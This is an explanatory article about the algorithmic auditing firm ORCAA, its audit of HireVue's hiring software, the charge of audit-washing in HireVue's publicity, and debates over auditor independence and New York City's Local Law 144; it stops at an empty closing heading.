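# ORCAA and the debate over AI auditing: independence, standards and audit-washing

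## What ORCAA does and what it calls an audit

An algorithmic audit examines an algorithm in a particular use to find out whom it could fail and whether it meets stated criteria. Employers use algorithms to rank job applicants, insurers use them to set prices, and lenders use them to predict who will repay. The people affected rarely learn how the algorithm produced its result, and lawmakers, researchers and some of the companies themselves have turned to auditors to find out. O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, or ORCAA, is a small American firm that has sold such audits since the field's early years. Its 2020 audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, became a standard example in the debate over whether an audit holds anyone to account when the audited company pays for it.

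### The firm

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician, founded ORCAA in July 2016. She had earned a doctorate at Harvard, taught at Barnard College and worked as a quantitative analyst at the hedge fund D.E. Shaw, according to *Cathy O'Neil*, a profile by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By 2011 she had left finance for advertising technology. According to Amstat News (2023), the American Statistical Association's magazine, she joined Occupy Wall Street and came to think that data science was making lucky people luckier and unlucky people unluckier. Her book on the subject, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, came out two months after she founded ORCAA.

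O'Neil (2016) announced ORCAA in a blog post, *Auditing Algorithms*, when the firm had a web page, a legal filing and no clients. She wrote that it would begin as a consultancy and, if all went well, become "a more formal auditing firm, with open methodologies and toolkits". Ten years later, ORCAA still calls itself a consultancy. It has explained its methods in articles, slides and testimony, but Pilot, its software for measuring bias, is proprietary and has a patent pending.

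ORCAA's website lists nine affiliates, mostly academics, and three officers: O'Neil, the chief executive; Tom Adams, a lawyer; and Jacob Appel, who conducts audits and designs the tests. The firm's main product is the algorithmic audit, which ends in a written report on one system in one use. Pilot, which is narrower, compares how different groups fare. ORCAA uses it for the annual bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires of automated hiring tools. If the client has no data on race or gender, ORCAA infers them. The firm also advises organisations on AI governance and runs training. It works with the Duke Institute for Health Innovation to help makers of health software with HTI-1, a US federal rule of December 2023 that requires more detailed reporting on predictive tools.

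ORCAA also offers a service it calls cockpit design. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) compared a deployed AI system to an aeroplane: engineers inspect it before take-off, but nobody would fly in one without instruments. The dials in an AI cockpit measure the most likely failures, and the redlines mark the values at which somebody has to act. O'Neil gave the auditor two jobs, inspecting the plane and helping to design the cockpit, and these can conflict.

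ORCAA describes its clients as private firms, regulatory agencies and state attorneys general. The logos on its site include those of HireVue, Siemens, Consumer Reports, the city of Amsterdam, the Illinois attorney general, and the agencies that regulate insurance in Colorado and Washington, DC. Uber bought a review of its AI governance from ORCAA, and Appel (2024), in *Uber publishes ORCAA's report on its AI governance*, congratulated Uber on its "impressive work". Uber now quotes a favourable passage from the review on its website.

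These clients are probably not typical of the companies that use algorithms. In an early 2020 interview for AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions of what it means not to be racist*, O'Neil said that her clients tended to have thoughtful algorithms, and that the makers of the really destructive ones would never hire her. At the time, ORCAA had produced public documentation for only one audit, of the landlord-rating company Rentlogic, and the contract did not require Rentlogic to release it.

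### Internal, client-paid and outsider audits

In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine its algorithm. In a client-paid audit, the organisation chooses and pays an outside firm to do so, as HireVue did with ORCAA. In an outsider audit, researchers, journalists or campaigners examine the system without a contract. ORCAA's work for regulators does not fit neatly into these categories, because the company under examination is not the one paying.

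The usual terms for auditors and audits can be confusing because researchers classify them differently. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of who audits AI and to what effect, calls auditors "internal" if they have a contract with the target of the audit and "external" if they don't, which puts ORCAA in the same class as a company's own staff. Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the survey, is also an ORCAA affiliate. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (Hasan, Brown and colleagues), which draws on experience at the auditing firm BABL AI, instead distinguishes "second-party assessments" from third-party audits. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (Magaard, 2026) also uses both labels but counts the two kinds together, finding that fewer than twenty such audits of deployed systems had been published in the whole Global South in ten years.

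Laws and companies use the terms "independent" and "third-party" more loosely. When the US Department of Justice settled with Facebook over bias in its advertising, the consulting firm Guidehouse served as the "independent third-party reviewer", a phrase Birhane and colleagues quote. ORCAA called its own audit of HireVue "independent". "Third-party" can therefore mean either a firm paid by the audited company or a group with no tie to it, so it is safest to check who hired the auditor.

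An auditor the company hasn't hired usually has to rely on data scraped from the system or collected from its users, whereas a hired firm can read internal documents and question the engineers.

### The four steps

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the public summary of the HireVue work, presents an audit as "an extended conversation" in four steps.

The auditors start by defining the use case, meaning which algorithm is used, by whom, and for what decision. At HireVue, the use case was ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Software scored candidates' recorded interview answers and their performance in psychometric games, then ranked them. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. ORCAA insists on defining the use case because the same algorithm can cause different harms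 in different settings. In *Auditing as policy*, a note for the OECD, O'Neil (2023) gave the example of a diabetes risk score, which a doctor may use to keep a patient well and an employer may use as a pretext for not hiring her. She conceded in the same note that the method works poorly for something as broad as ChatGPT, which she thought nobody could audit comprehensively. There, the auditor can only choose particular groups and harms and examine them one pair at a time.

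ORCAA then interviews each group of stakeholders about how the system could fail and what that would mean for them. For HireVue, it spoke to the company's own teams, one of its customers, a researcher on AI fairness, and three organisations that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates.

In the third step, the auditors enter the answers in the Ethical Matrix, a grid with a row for each stakeholder group and a column for each concern. The bioethicist Ben Mepham devised the original matrix, according to a note in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article in which ORCAA sets out its methods. To fill a cell, the auditors weigh how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. Red marks a serious harm or the breach of a hard constraint such as a law, yellow marks a lesser concern, and green marks a stakeholder whom the system serves well.

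The table below is an illustration for a hiring tool. Its concerns resemble those in the HireVue summary, but the colour ratings and wording are not ORCAA's.

| Stakeholder | Scores differ between groups | The format shuts some people out | Candidates do not know how the tool judges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates | Red: rejection for reasons unrelated to ability | Yellow: some lack a quiet room or a good camera | Yellow: harder to prepare |
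| Neuro-atypical candidates | Yellow: too little data to measure a gap | Red: one misread question can end an application | Yellow: harder to ask for an adjustment |
| Employer | Red: possible breach of discrimination law | Yellow: loses good applicants | Green: little direct effect |
| Vendor | Red: customers cannot safely use the product | Yellow: complaints and redesign | Green: little direct effect |

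Reading down a column shows whom a given failure harms, which is often not the buyer of the software. ORCAA gives the example of a payment company's fraud detector. A false alarm freezes an honest customer's account, which is a serious problem for the customer and a moderate one for the company. A missed fraud hurts the company but doesn't matter to other customers. Someone who tuned the detector only to limit the company's losses would freeze too many accounts.

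Finally, the auditors and the client plan remedies, listing tasks for each priority concern. One of HireVue's tasks was to study whether a candidate's accent affected the score.

This differs from a financial audit, in which an accountant checks the books against rules that existed before the engagement began. ORCAA checked HireVue's assessments against one legal standard, but most of the agenda came from the interviews. According to the summary, the "areas of concern" it lists do not mean failure to meet an agreed standard.

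### Explainable Fairness

When a cell under "scores differ between groups" is red, the auditor still has to measure the difference. ORCAA does this with a method called Explainable Fairness. *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024) sets out the method for lawyers. The auditor first chooses a protected group, such as women, and then an outcome, such as an invitation to interview. The last step is to measure the difference in outcomes and try to explain it.

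In the third step, the auditors look for legitimate explanations for differences in outcomes. If fewer women than men get interviews, for example, they might ask whether the men who applied had more years of relevant experience. If so, they compare men and women with the same experience and measure the gap again. They repeat this until the gap is small or they run out of legitimate explanations, and they consider any large gap that remains a problem.

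O'Neil (2022), in *Explainable Fairness*, a set of slides, worked the loop through for car insurance. The outcome is the loss ratio, the share of a customer's premium that the insurer pays back in claims:

loss ratio = losses ÷ premium = 1 − expense ratio − profit ratio

If white customers have a higher loss ratio than Black customers, they get more back for each dollar. Different costs of serving the two groups might justify that. Different profit margins probably could not. The auditor first runs a regression with race as the only explanatory variable:

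loss ratio = c + β₁ × race + error

If β₁ is tiny or statistically insignificant, the test ends there. Otherwise the insurer may propose factors that explain the gap, for example a credit-based insurance score, and each has to pass a balancing test:

balance = (how well the factor predicts the loss ratio) ÷ (how well race predicts the factor)

Both quantities are R², the share of variation that a regression explains. If the credit score explained 12% of the variation in loss ratios and race explained 4% of the variation in credit scores (invented figures), the balance would be 12/4, or 3. A high balance means the factor is strongly related to loss ratios and only weakly related to race. The auditor adds to the first regression the factors that pass, then checks β₁ again.

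The slides do not settle whether 3 is high enough. They use placeholders for the minimum balance ("x"), the most that race may predict any single factor ("y"), and the most that all the factors together may predict race ("z"). They also allow for factors that are exempt from the test. In a comment on one slide, Appel expected insurers to insist on using the car's value, and thought ORCAA would have to allow it even if it correlated highly with race.

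Choosing which factors are legitimate therefore requires judgement, and no regression can remove it. ORCAA acknowledges this in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, as reprinted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, using the example of FICO scores, the credit scores that US mortgage lenders use. Lenders would call the scores legitimate because they measure creditworthiness. But mortgage payments have long counted towards the score, while rent began to count only in 2014 and only in some versions. This favours homeowners, and decades of racist lending shaped who owns a home. Controlling for FICO scores makes part of the racial gap in mortgage denials disappear from the result. ORCAA says that whether to treat the scores as legitimate is a question of ethics and policy, and leaves it to others.

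Who those others are depends on the engagement. In Colorado, where ORCAA helped the state's insurance regulator to implement a 2021 law, the draft rule for life insurers allowed controls for the type of policy, the size of the death benefit, and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. It would also require an insurer to investigate further if approval rates differed between races by a statistically significant margin of more than five percentage points. The California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on ORCAA's method, includes a flowchart that labels this stage "negotiate". A regulator can negotiate with the company when it is involved, but a company that commissions an audit voluntarily may have nobody to negotiate with except the auditor it is paying.

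### The impact ratio

The simplest measure of a gap, the impact ratio, leaves out legitimate factors. It is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. HireVue and ORCAA call it the adverse impact ratio. In the HireVue summary's example, 75% of men and 70% of women pass an assessment, so the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 0.93.

The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, the US legal term for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group. It is a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, and is not legally binding. The example's ratio of 0.93 is well above the threshold.

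HireVue's procedure treated a ratio above 0.8 as reassuring only with at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. It treated a ratio below 0.8 in a small sample as inconclusive. HireVue also ran a z-test, which estimates how easily chance alone could produce the gap, and refused to release an assessment if both the size of the gap and the z-test pointed to adverse impact.

The two checks can disagree. With 200 men and 200 women in the example, 150 men and 140 women would pass, a difference that could easily be due to luck. With 2,000 of each, 1,500 men and 1,400 women would pass, and luck would no longer be a plausible explanation, even though the ratio is 0.93 in both cases.

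The ratio can also hide a large gap in failure rates, because it compares only pass rates. If 95% of men and 80% of women passed, the ratio would be 0.84, still above the threshold, but women would have failed four times as often as men. A good ratio also doesn't show that equally qualified people fared equally. If the women who applied were better qualified than the men, equal pass rates would hide a bias against them. Detecting that bias would require controlling for qualifications, the kind of control that Explainable Fairness adds.

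The calculation leaves some people out. Employers often do not record disability or religion, so HireVue could not routinely compute a ratio for those groups. Candidates who saw the assessment but gave up before starting it are also missing. A ratio for one stage of hiring does not cover the other stages, so O'Neil's note for the OECD proposed separate measures for the average score, the share of women in each scoring tier and the share who get an interview.

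A hiring tool can select men and women at the same rate but base its choices on a quality that has little to do with the job. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe a US health algorithm that predicted patients' future costs when hospitals wanted to know who was sickest. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. ORCAA checked how accurately HireVue's models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, which is different from checking whether high scorers went on to do the job well.

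## Audit-washing and the HireVue audit

A company that pays for an audit usually decides how to announce the result. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Goodman and Tréhu warn that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a company complies with laws and norms, and lets the company "claim credit without doing the work". They call this audit-washing, after greenwashing, in which a firm gains a reputation for sustainability by taking trivial steps.

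They think anyone setting up an audit should answer some basic questions. Who carries it out, and with what qualifications, independence and access to data? Does it cover only the model, or also the people who set its goals and can overrule it? Is it meant to show compliance with a law, back up the company's own claims, or serve some wider ethical aim? What methods and standard does the auditor use to reach a verdict? If there is no agreed standard, they want the auditor at least to explain the one it used.

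The term "audit-washing" covers three quite different failures. Sometimes the auditor checks too little to support the conclusion. The German Marshall Fund paper cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission, which suggested perfect compliance during a period when several courts ruled against Google over its services. Sometimes the audit is competent but narrow, and the company presents it as broad. Sometimes the audit is sound, but the company does little in response. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at the firm Relman Colfax. Their final report, in 2020, was scathing, and Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would not make "every change they call for".

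These failures need different remedies. Stricter standards for auditors would help prevent weak audits, but they would not have helped at Facebook, because nobody had the power to make the company act.

### Criticism of facial analysis

HireVue's interview software used to score candidates partly on how their faces moved. In 2019 a HireVue executive said that 10% to 30% of a competency score could be tied to facial analysis, according to VentureBeat. That November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2019) filed a complaint with the FTC, accusing HireVue of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of judging applicants with an opaque, proprietary algorithm. EPIC (2021) later recalled that the complaint also objected to HireVue's claims that it could measure "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the AI fairness expert on HireVue's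 advisory board, resigned over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis.

Some critics doubted that facial analysis of job applicants could work at all. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a Northeastern University professor who studies emotion, said in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that a face does not on its own reveal emotion or character.

HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020. It later said that software had become so much better at analysing language that visual data no longer added much. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, admitted to Wired that public outcry had also played a part. According to *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), HireVue told Fortune that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of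 customer contact. These figures don't measure the same thing as the executive's 10% to 30%, but together the two sets suggest that faces had counted for far more in the scores than they added to the predictions.

### The audit and its report

ORCAA conducted its audit in April and May 2020, after HireVue had made this decision, and dated its public report 15 December. The report lists the removal of visual features among HireVue's remedies but notes that it began before the audit. Older models kept the features until their annual review, and the removal was still under way in December. ORCAA recorded stakeholders' worry that the software would send candidates with head or face coverings to a human reviewer more often than others. It said it was unclear whether this would help or hurt those candidates, and reported no measurement of the issue.

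ORCAA examined HireVue's pre-built early-career assessments, which score general qualities such as adaptability. The audit left out custom assessments, which HireVue designs to predict something a particular employer cares about, such as sales or how long employees stay. ORCAA wrote on the first page that this "was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" and that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging use case because hard cases are more instructive.

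The main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA also said it found no operational risks for clients using them.

The most specific problem the audit reported concerned short answers. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they were inaudible or contained too little speech. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups. A key reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the algorithm score such answers, and the difference between groups disappeared.

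The audit led to a real change. The change equalised how often the software passed candidates to a human, but not necessarily how well they did. If the algorithm marks short answers harshly, candidates who give more of them could be worse off than when a person looked at the video. ORCAA published no figures on how these candidates scored afterwards.

The report's tables list twenty remedial steps. Six had begun or finished before the audit, and HireVue had completed four more since. The other ten were in progress or planned, including two on accents. ORCAA said it had accepted HireVue's assurances about the status of the steps and had "not independently validated their implementation".

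### The press release

HireVue published the results on 12 January 2021 in a press release (HireVue, 2021) and in an *Industry leadership* blog post by its chief data scientist (Zuloaga, 2021). The table compares the release with the report.

| | ORCAA's report | HireVue's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One use case, "not a comprehensive audit" | Subtitle: ORCAA "Reviews HireVue's AI Algorithms"; the text names the early-career assessment |
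| Choice of use case | "not necessarily common or representative" | "a representative use case" |
| Main finding | "The assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias | "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias |
| Remedies | ORCAA did not verify them | Does not mention this |
| Facial analysis | Phase-out began before the audit; some older models still used it | "proactively removed" from new assessments; does not mention older ones |

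In ORCAA's sentence, "the assessments" are the pre-built ones in the use case it audited. HireVue replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets, so the finding reads as a verdict on its assessments in general. Zuloaga's post puts the company's name inside the quotation without brackets. The release does say which assessment ORCAA audited, so a careful reader would know that the audit was narrow. But the release also uses the word "representative", which implies that the finding generalises, and ORCAA had warned against generalising.

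HireVue did not credit the audit for the end of facial analysis, and said in its release that it took that step "independently". But it announced the two together, and ORCAA also paired them. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), a two-sentence post, sent readers to Wired for the news of both and to HireVue for the full report. The post did not correct the word "representative". The Wired article reported that, according to HireVue, the audit showed that its software "does not harbor bias", a broader claim than any in ORCAA's report.

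Readers had to accept HireVue's terms before downloading the report, and the terms barred them from sharing it. Critics could therefore read ORCAA's caveat about the use case but could not safely quote it. By April 2022, however, HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) had quoted the caveat that the audit was not comprehensive.

### Engler's charge and the replies

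Two weeks after the release, Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit in a Fast Company article, which Low (2021) reposted the next day in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Engler argued that a partial quotation and misleading phrasing suggested that ORCAA had found HireVue's many assessments free of bias. He wrote that the audit had not examined the assessments that drew the criticism, which used facial analysis or predicted job performance. HireVue seemed to him "more interested in favorable press than legitimate introspection".

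He also criticised the audit itself, in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021). He wrote that ORCAA had relied on HireVue's documents and on conversations, without analysing the company's data or testing its models, and that under clear standards the work might count only as "a case study or review". He compared it with an audit of Pymetrics, a rival maker of hiring software, by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined seven models, some picked at random, had access to data and source code, and generated artificial data to stress-test the code. Their audit went deeper than ORCAA's, but Christo Wilson, who led the team, told HR Brew that the researchers had not tested whether the software selected people who would be good at the job.

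Engler overstated ORCAA's caveat in the Brookings paper, writing that ORCAA itself noted that its audit "was not representative of HireVue's models". ORCAA had written "not necessarily", which still contradicts the press release but leaves open the possibility that the use case was typical. Zuloaga later argued that it was, saying in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* that the use case had "substantial overlap" with the assessments most HireVue candidates take. HireVue did not publish figures on that overlap, so readers could not judge for themselves.

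Parker told VentureBeat that HireVue had not mischaracterised the results and he was proud of them. The company also pointed out that it had made the report available and that the release specified the scenario. Zuloaga defended the download terms in TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*, saying that HireVue wanted people to read the report but did not want it "quoted haphazardly". This defence is awkward because HireVue had changed the subject of the statement it quoted from the report.

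Zuloaga told HR Brew that HireVue had put no limits on what ORCAA could see, and that her team had supplied all the specific analyses of the data and models that ORCAA asked for. Engler's objection, that ORCAA did not run its own analyses, is compatible with her account. Frida Polli, chief executive of the competitor Pymetrics, told TechTarget more bluntly that HireVue gave answers and "nobody confirmed anything". Parker replied that the lines of code mattered less than how HireVue had thought through the effects on the people involved. That is a reasonable view of what an audit should study, but it doesn't explain why readers should rely on the company's own calculations.

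Accounts also differ on who wanted the audit to be so narrow. In the article that Low reposted, Engler said the report showed that ORCAA had proposed more holistic examinations, which would make HireVue responsible for the narrow scope. But Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any kind of audit, including one of its whole process, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case. The evidence favours Zuloaga's account. The published report mentions no broader proposal, only ORCAA's advice to choose a challenging case. ORCAA's method also starts from a single use case, and its chief strategist, Jacob Appel, defended the choice as his firm's own. He told TechTarget that they had worked hard to find a case they could "explore exhaustively", and that if the audit felt too narrow, the answer might be more audits of other specific contexts. It is still unclear who left out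 the custom assessments, because HireVue had a say in choosing the case.

Appel told VentureBeat that people with complaints about how HireVue released the results should see a connection with the lack of legal standards for audits. He suggested requiring companies to disclose audit reports, as listed companies must disclose their financial statements. O'Neil declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not discuss the audit. Nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports, according to the same article, so her silence is little evidence of what she thought of the press release.

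### A narrow audit presented as broad

HireVue's publicity fits one sense of audit-washing, which is presenting a narrow audit as a broad one. ORCAA stated the limits of its work, and HireVue then dropped or reversed the most important of them. In The Markup, Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but said that turning it into marketing was undermining the legitimacy of the whole field.

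The criticism that the audit was weak also has some merit. Interviewing people whom a tool might harm is a good way to decide what to test, and here it led to the discovery about short answers. But such interviews are weak evidence for a general claim that the product works, particularly when the company ran the tests and the auditor accepted the repairs without checking them. The claim that HireVue ignored the findings has less support, since the company reported four new steps within months. ORCAA's report cannot show whether the company finished the rest.

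ORCAA's wording made the publicity easier to write. ORCAA used the phrase "work as advertised," but its report never lists the advertised claims it checked. HireVue's advertising was part of what EPIC had complained about, so a reader who knew of the complaint could easily think the phrase cleared the company. The report also states that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies" with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one use case. It reports no operational risks for clients, although the study of accents was unfinished.

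The report ends by crediting HireVue, ORCAA's client, for the voluntary audit, which it calls "evidence that HireVue cares about issues of fairness and bias". Kahn drew a similar conclusion in Fortune, calling HireVue an example for other businesses, and ORCAA reposted that praise on its website.

O'Neil had told AlgorithmWatch early in 2020 that ORCAA had "very little leverage" over whether clients published its audits. It presumably had little more leverage over their press releases, but it wrote the sentence that HireVue quoted. It could have written instead that HireVue's tests of its pre-built early-career assessments met the four-fifths rule for race, ethnicity, gender and age, and that ORCAA had not rerun those tests. HireVue would have found that much harder to present as a verdict on the whole company.

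## Independence: who pays, and whether a legal mandate helps

HireVue chose ORCAA, paid it and then announced the result. Critics of client-paid audits think this arrangement produces unreliable findings even when everyone involved is honest. Their argument has three premises:

1. The client chooses the auditor and pays it.
2. An audit involves many choices that a reasonable auditor could make either way.
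3. Nothing punishes an auditor who makes those choices leniently.

Clients almost certainly also prefer good results, so findings will tend to favour them. This can happen without bribes or falsified numbers, because clients can return to the auditors whose sincere judgements they like, while stricter auditors lose business. But a tendency across many audits can't establish that ORCAA went easy on HireVue.

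### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of client-paid audits by definition, but it matters only if payment affects what auditors report. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence from other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool distributed by the government than when the inspected firms paid them. Car owners who could choose their inspectors picked lenient ones and were less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

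None of these studies covered algorithms. But if commercial pressure can sway the result of an emissions test, which has a fixed limit, it can probably also sway a judgement about which racial gaps have a legitimate explanation.

The second premise describes ORCAA's method well. Its auditors help choose the use case, decide whom to interview, colour the cells of the Ethical Matrix and judge which explanations count. Outsiders can rarely tell whether they chose well. When AlgorithmWatch asked O'Neil how to resolve the conflict of interest in certification, she replied, "This is hard." She said part of the problem was that the client pays, and the other part was that nobody really understands algorithms, so people trust the algorithm and then trust the auditor.

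The third premise needs a qualification. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to children's toys, and found accreditation schemes wherever the audited company selects and pays a third-party auditor. Algorithm auditors had no comparable scheme. They do have reputations, and ORCAA's suffered some damage over HireVue. Raji's paper cites the HireVue audit as an example of how a company can manipulate the work of hired consultants, although ORCAA lists her as an affiliate. But critics could attack that audit only because HireVue had published it. A lenient report kept under a nondisclosure agreement poses much less risk to the auditor's reputation.

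O'Neil also worried that the makers of the worst algorithms would never hire her, which is a separate problem. Even if every auditor were strict, voluntary audits would make the industry look better than it is, because companies with something to hide would avoid them. Changing who pays for audits would not bring those companies in. O'Neil thought only "real, enforced federal regulation" would.

### Advising and auditing

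ORCAA sells advice as well as audits, including help with buying AI from vendors. Its service for makers of health software covers both preparing compliance reports and, for developers who have already drafted their own, "an independent expert review".

American financial auditors work under tighter limits. According to Raji and colleagues, independence rules prohibit close relationships with clients and stop auditors from helping to prepare the financial statements they audit. Regulators can fine auditors who break the rules or bar them from the industry. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 also requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate, and it created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Congress passed the act after the collapse of Enron, which had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion and had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well.

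These rules address two dangers. An auditor may hold back criticism to protect its consulting income, and one who helped build something may be slow to see its faults. There is evidence for the first danger. Emissions-testing garages with more services to sell were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Financial auditors produced worse audits when their clients seemed willing to buy other services from them later. But one study found that the chance to sell other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

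The closest equivalent would be if ORCAA designed a client's cockpit, then audited the system and judged whether the dials were adequate. ORCAA's description of its services contains no rule against this and no example of it.

There is a reasonable case for mixing the roles, since a company that wants to improve its product may well prefer an auditor who will help fix what it finds. HireVue repaired its handling of short answers this way. But when the client shows the result to customers as independent verification, a different firm should check the repairs, because ORCAA would be judging a plan it had helped to write.

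### Other payers and other auditors

O'Neil's remedy was to sell audits to employers that buy hiring tools. She told AlgorithmWatch that she had tried to convince large employers that they would be "on the hook" if an algorithm went wrong, but they didn't believe it. An employer deciding whether to buy a tool has good reason to want the truth about it. But once the employer has used the tool on thousands of applicants, a bad report could help them sue, so the employer's interest moves closer to the vendor's. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers have outside counsel conduct a "privileged review" of their bias audits, which would help keep any problems confidential.

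A regulator is a better client in this respect, because the company under examination can't replace the auditor or bury the report. ORCAA's work for Colorado's insurance regulator is an example. Some conflict can remain, because a firm that helps a regulator design a test may later want to sell it to the companies that must pass it. A regulator would be wise to set a waiting period. Regulators can also miss things. The US government's standards institute, NIST, regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring these only after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit, showed how much they mattered.

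O'Neil also wanted auditors to publish their methods and post their results regularly, "so people can complain about our methodology or what have you". Publication addresses the third premise because it gives critics something to punish. It does less to address the first two, because readers of a published audit still can't see the tests the auditor chose not to run.

Raji and colleagues prefer to take the choice of auditor away from the company, and suggest that a regulator or accreditation body should make it, or that a central fund should pay. They also want an oversight board, modelled on the one for financial auditors, that could discipline auditors, require them to rotate and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Rotation is the weakest of these ideas. An auditor that stays with a client may grow lenient, but it also learns how the client's systems work,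 and studies of rotation in finance have had mixed results.

They also propose giving outsiders protected access. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising algorithm, Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. Legal protection would let outsiders examine companies that would never commission an audit. It is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses O'Neil's worry about who hires her, but it would not by itself give outsiders access to a company's internal records.

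### The Pymetrics contract

An auditor can also take a company's money under a contract that limits what the money buys. The Northeastern University team that audited Pymetrics, HireVue's competitor, did this in 2020. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain that they considered working for free, but thought this would exploit the graduate students involved and set a precedent that only well-funded auditors could follow.

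Pymetrics instead paid the university a grant, in full, before the auditors delivered their findings, so it could not withhold money over a bad result. The team published the contract, the budget and a non-compete agreement signed by the lead auditor. Pymetrics could review the team's documents, but the auditors had the final say over the text. If they found a problem, Pymetrics had 30 days to fix it before the auditors could discuss it publicly, a practice borrowed from computer security. The auditors also kept their tests secret from the company until they had finished.

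These safeguards left the auditors free to publish at least one awkward finding, which was that nothing in the software stopped a Pymetrics data scientist from skipping the bias check and releasing a model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

Before starting, the auditors agreed not to challenge the company's use of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black men or Asian women. Raji and colleagues object that letting the company help frame the questions compromised the audit's independence. I would limit that objection to the choice of questions, because the contract protected the findings much better. The team did at least publish a list of what it had left out, so readers could see these limits.

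### New York makes audits compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144 tested whether a legal mandate would help. The city council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. Employers may use an automated hiring tool in the city only if it has had a bias audit in the past year and they have posted a summary of the results. ORCAA offers these audits to vendors and employers.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. An audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's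 FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that a vendor may have an independent auditor examine its own tool. The department enforces the law but does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

An earlier draft of the rule would have let a company's own staff conduct the audit if they had not worked on the tool. In the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the payroll company ADP asked the city to bring that version back, arguing that internal experts often know the systems best. The US Chamber of Commerce also wanted it back, warning that outside auditors had no universal standards and citing the German Marshall Fund's paper on audit-washing. That paper does raise concerns about weak outside audits, but it is an odd source to cite for letting companies audit themselves. BABL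 AI and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, welcomed the stricter rule.

New York's law falls well short of what O'Neil had proposed. She wanted companies to use only algorithms that an audit had found to comply with the law. New York requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

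### What the audits reported

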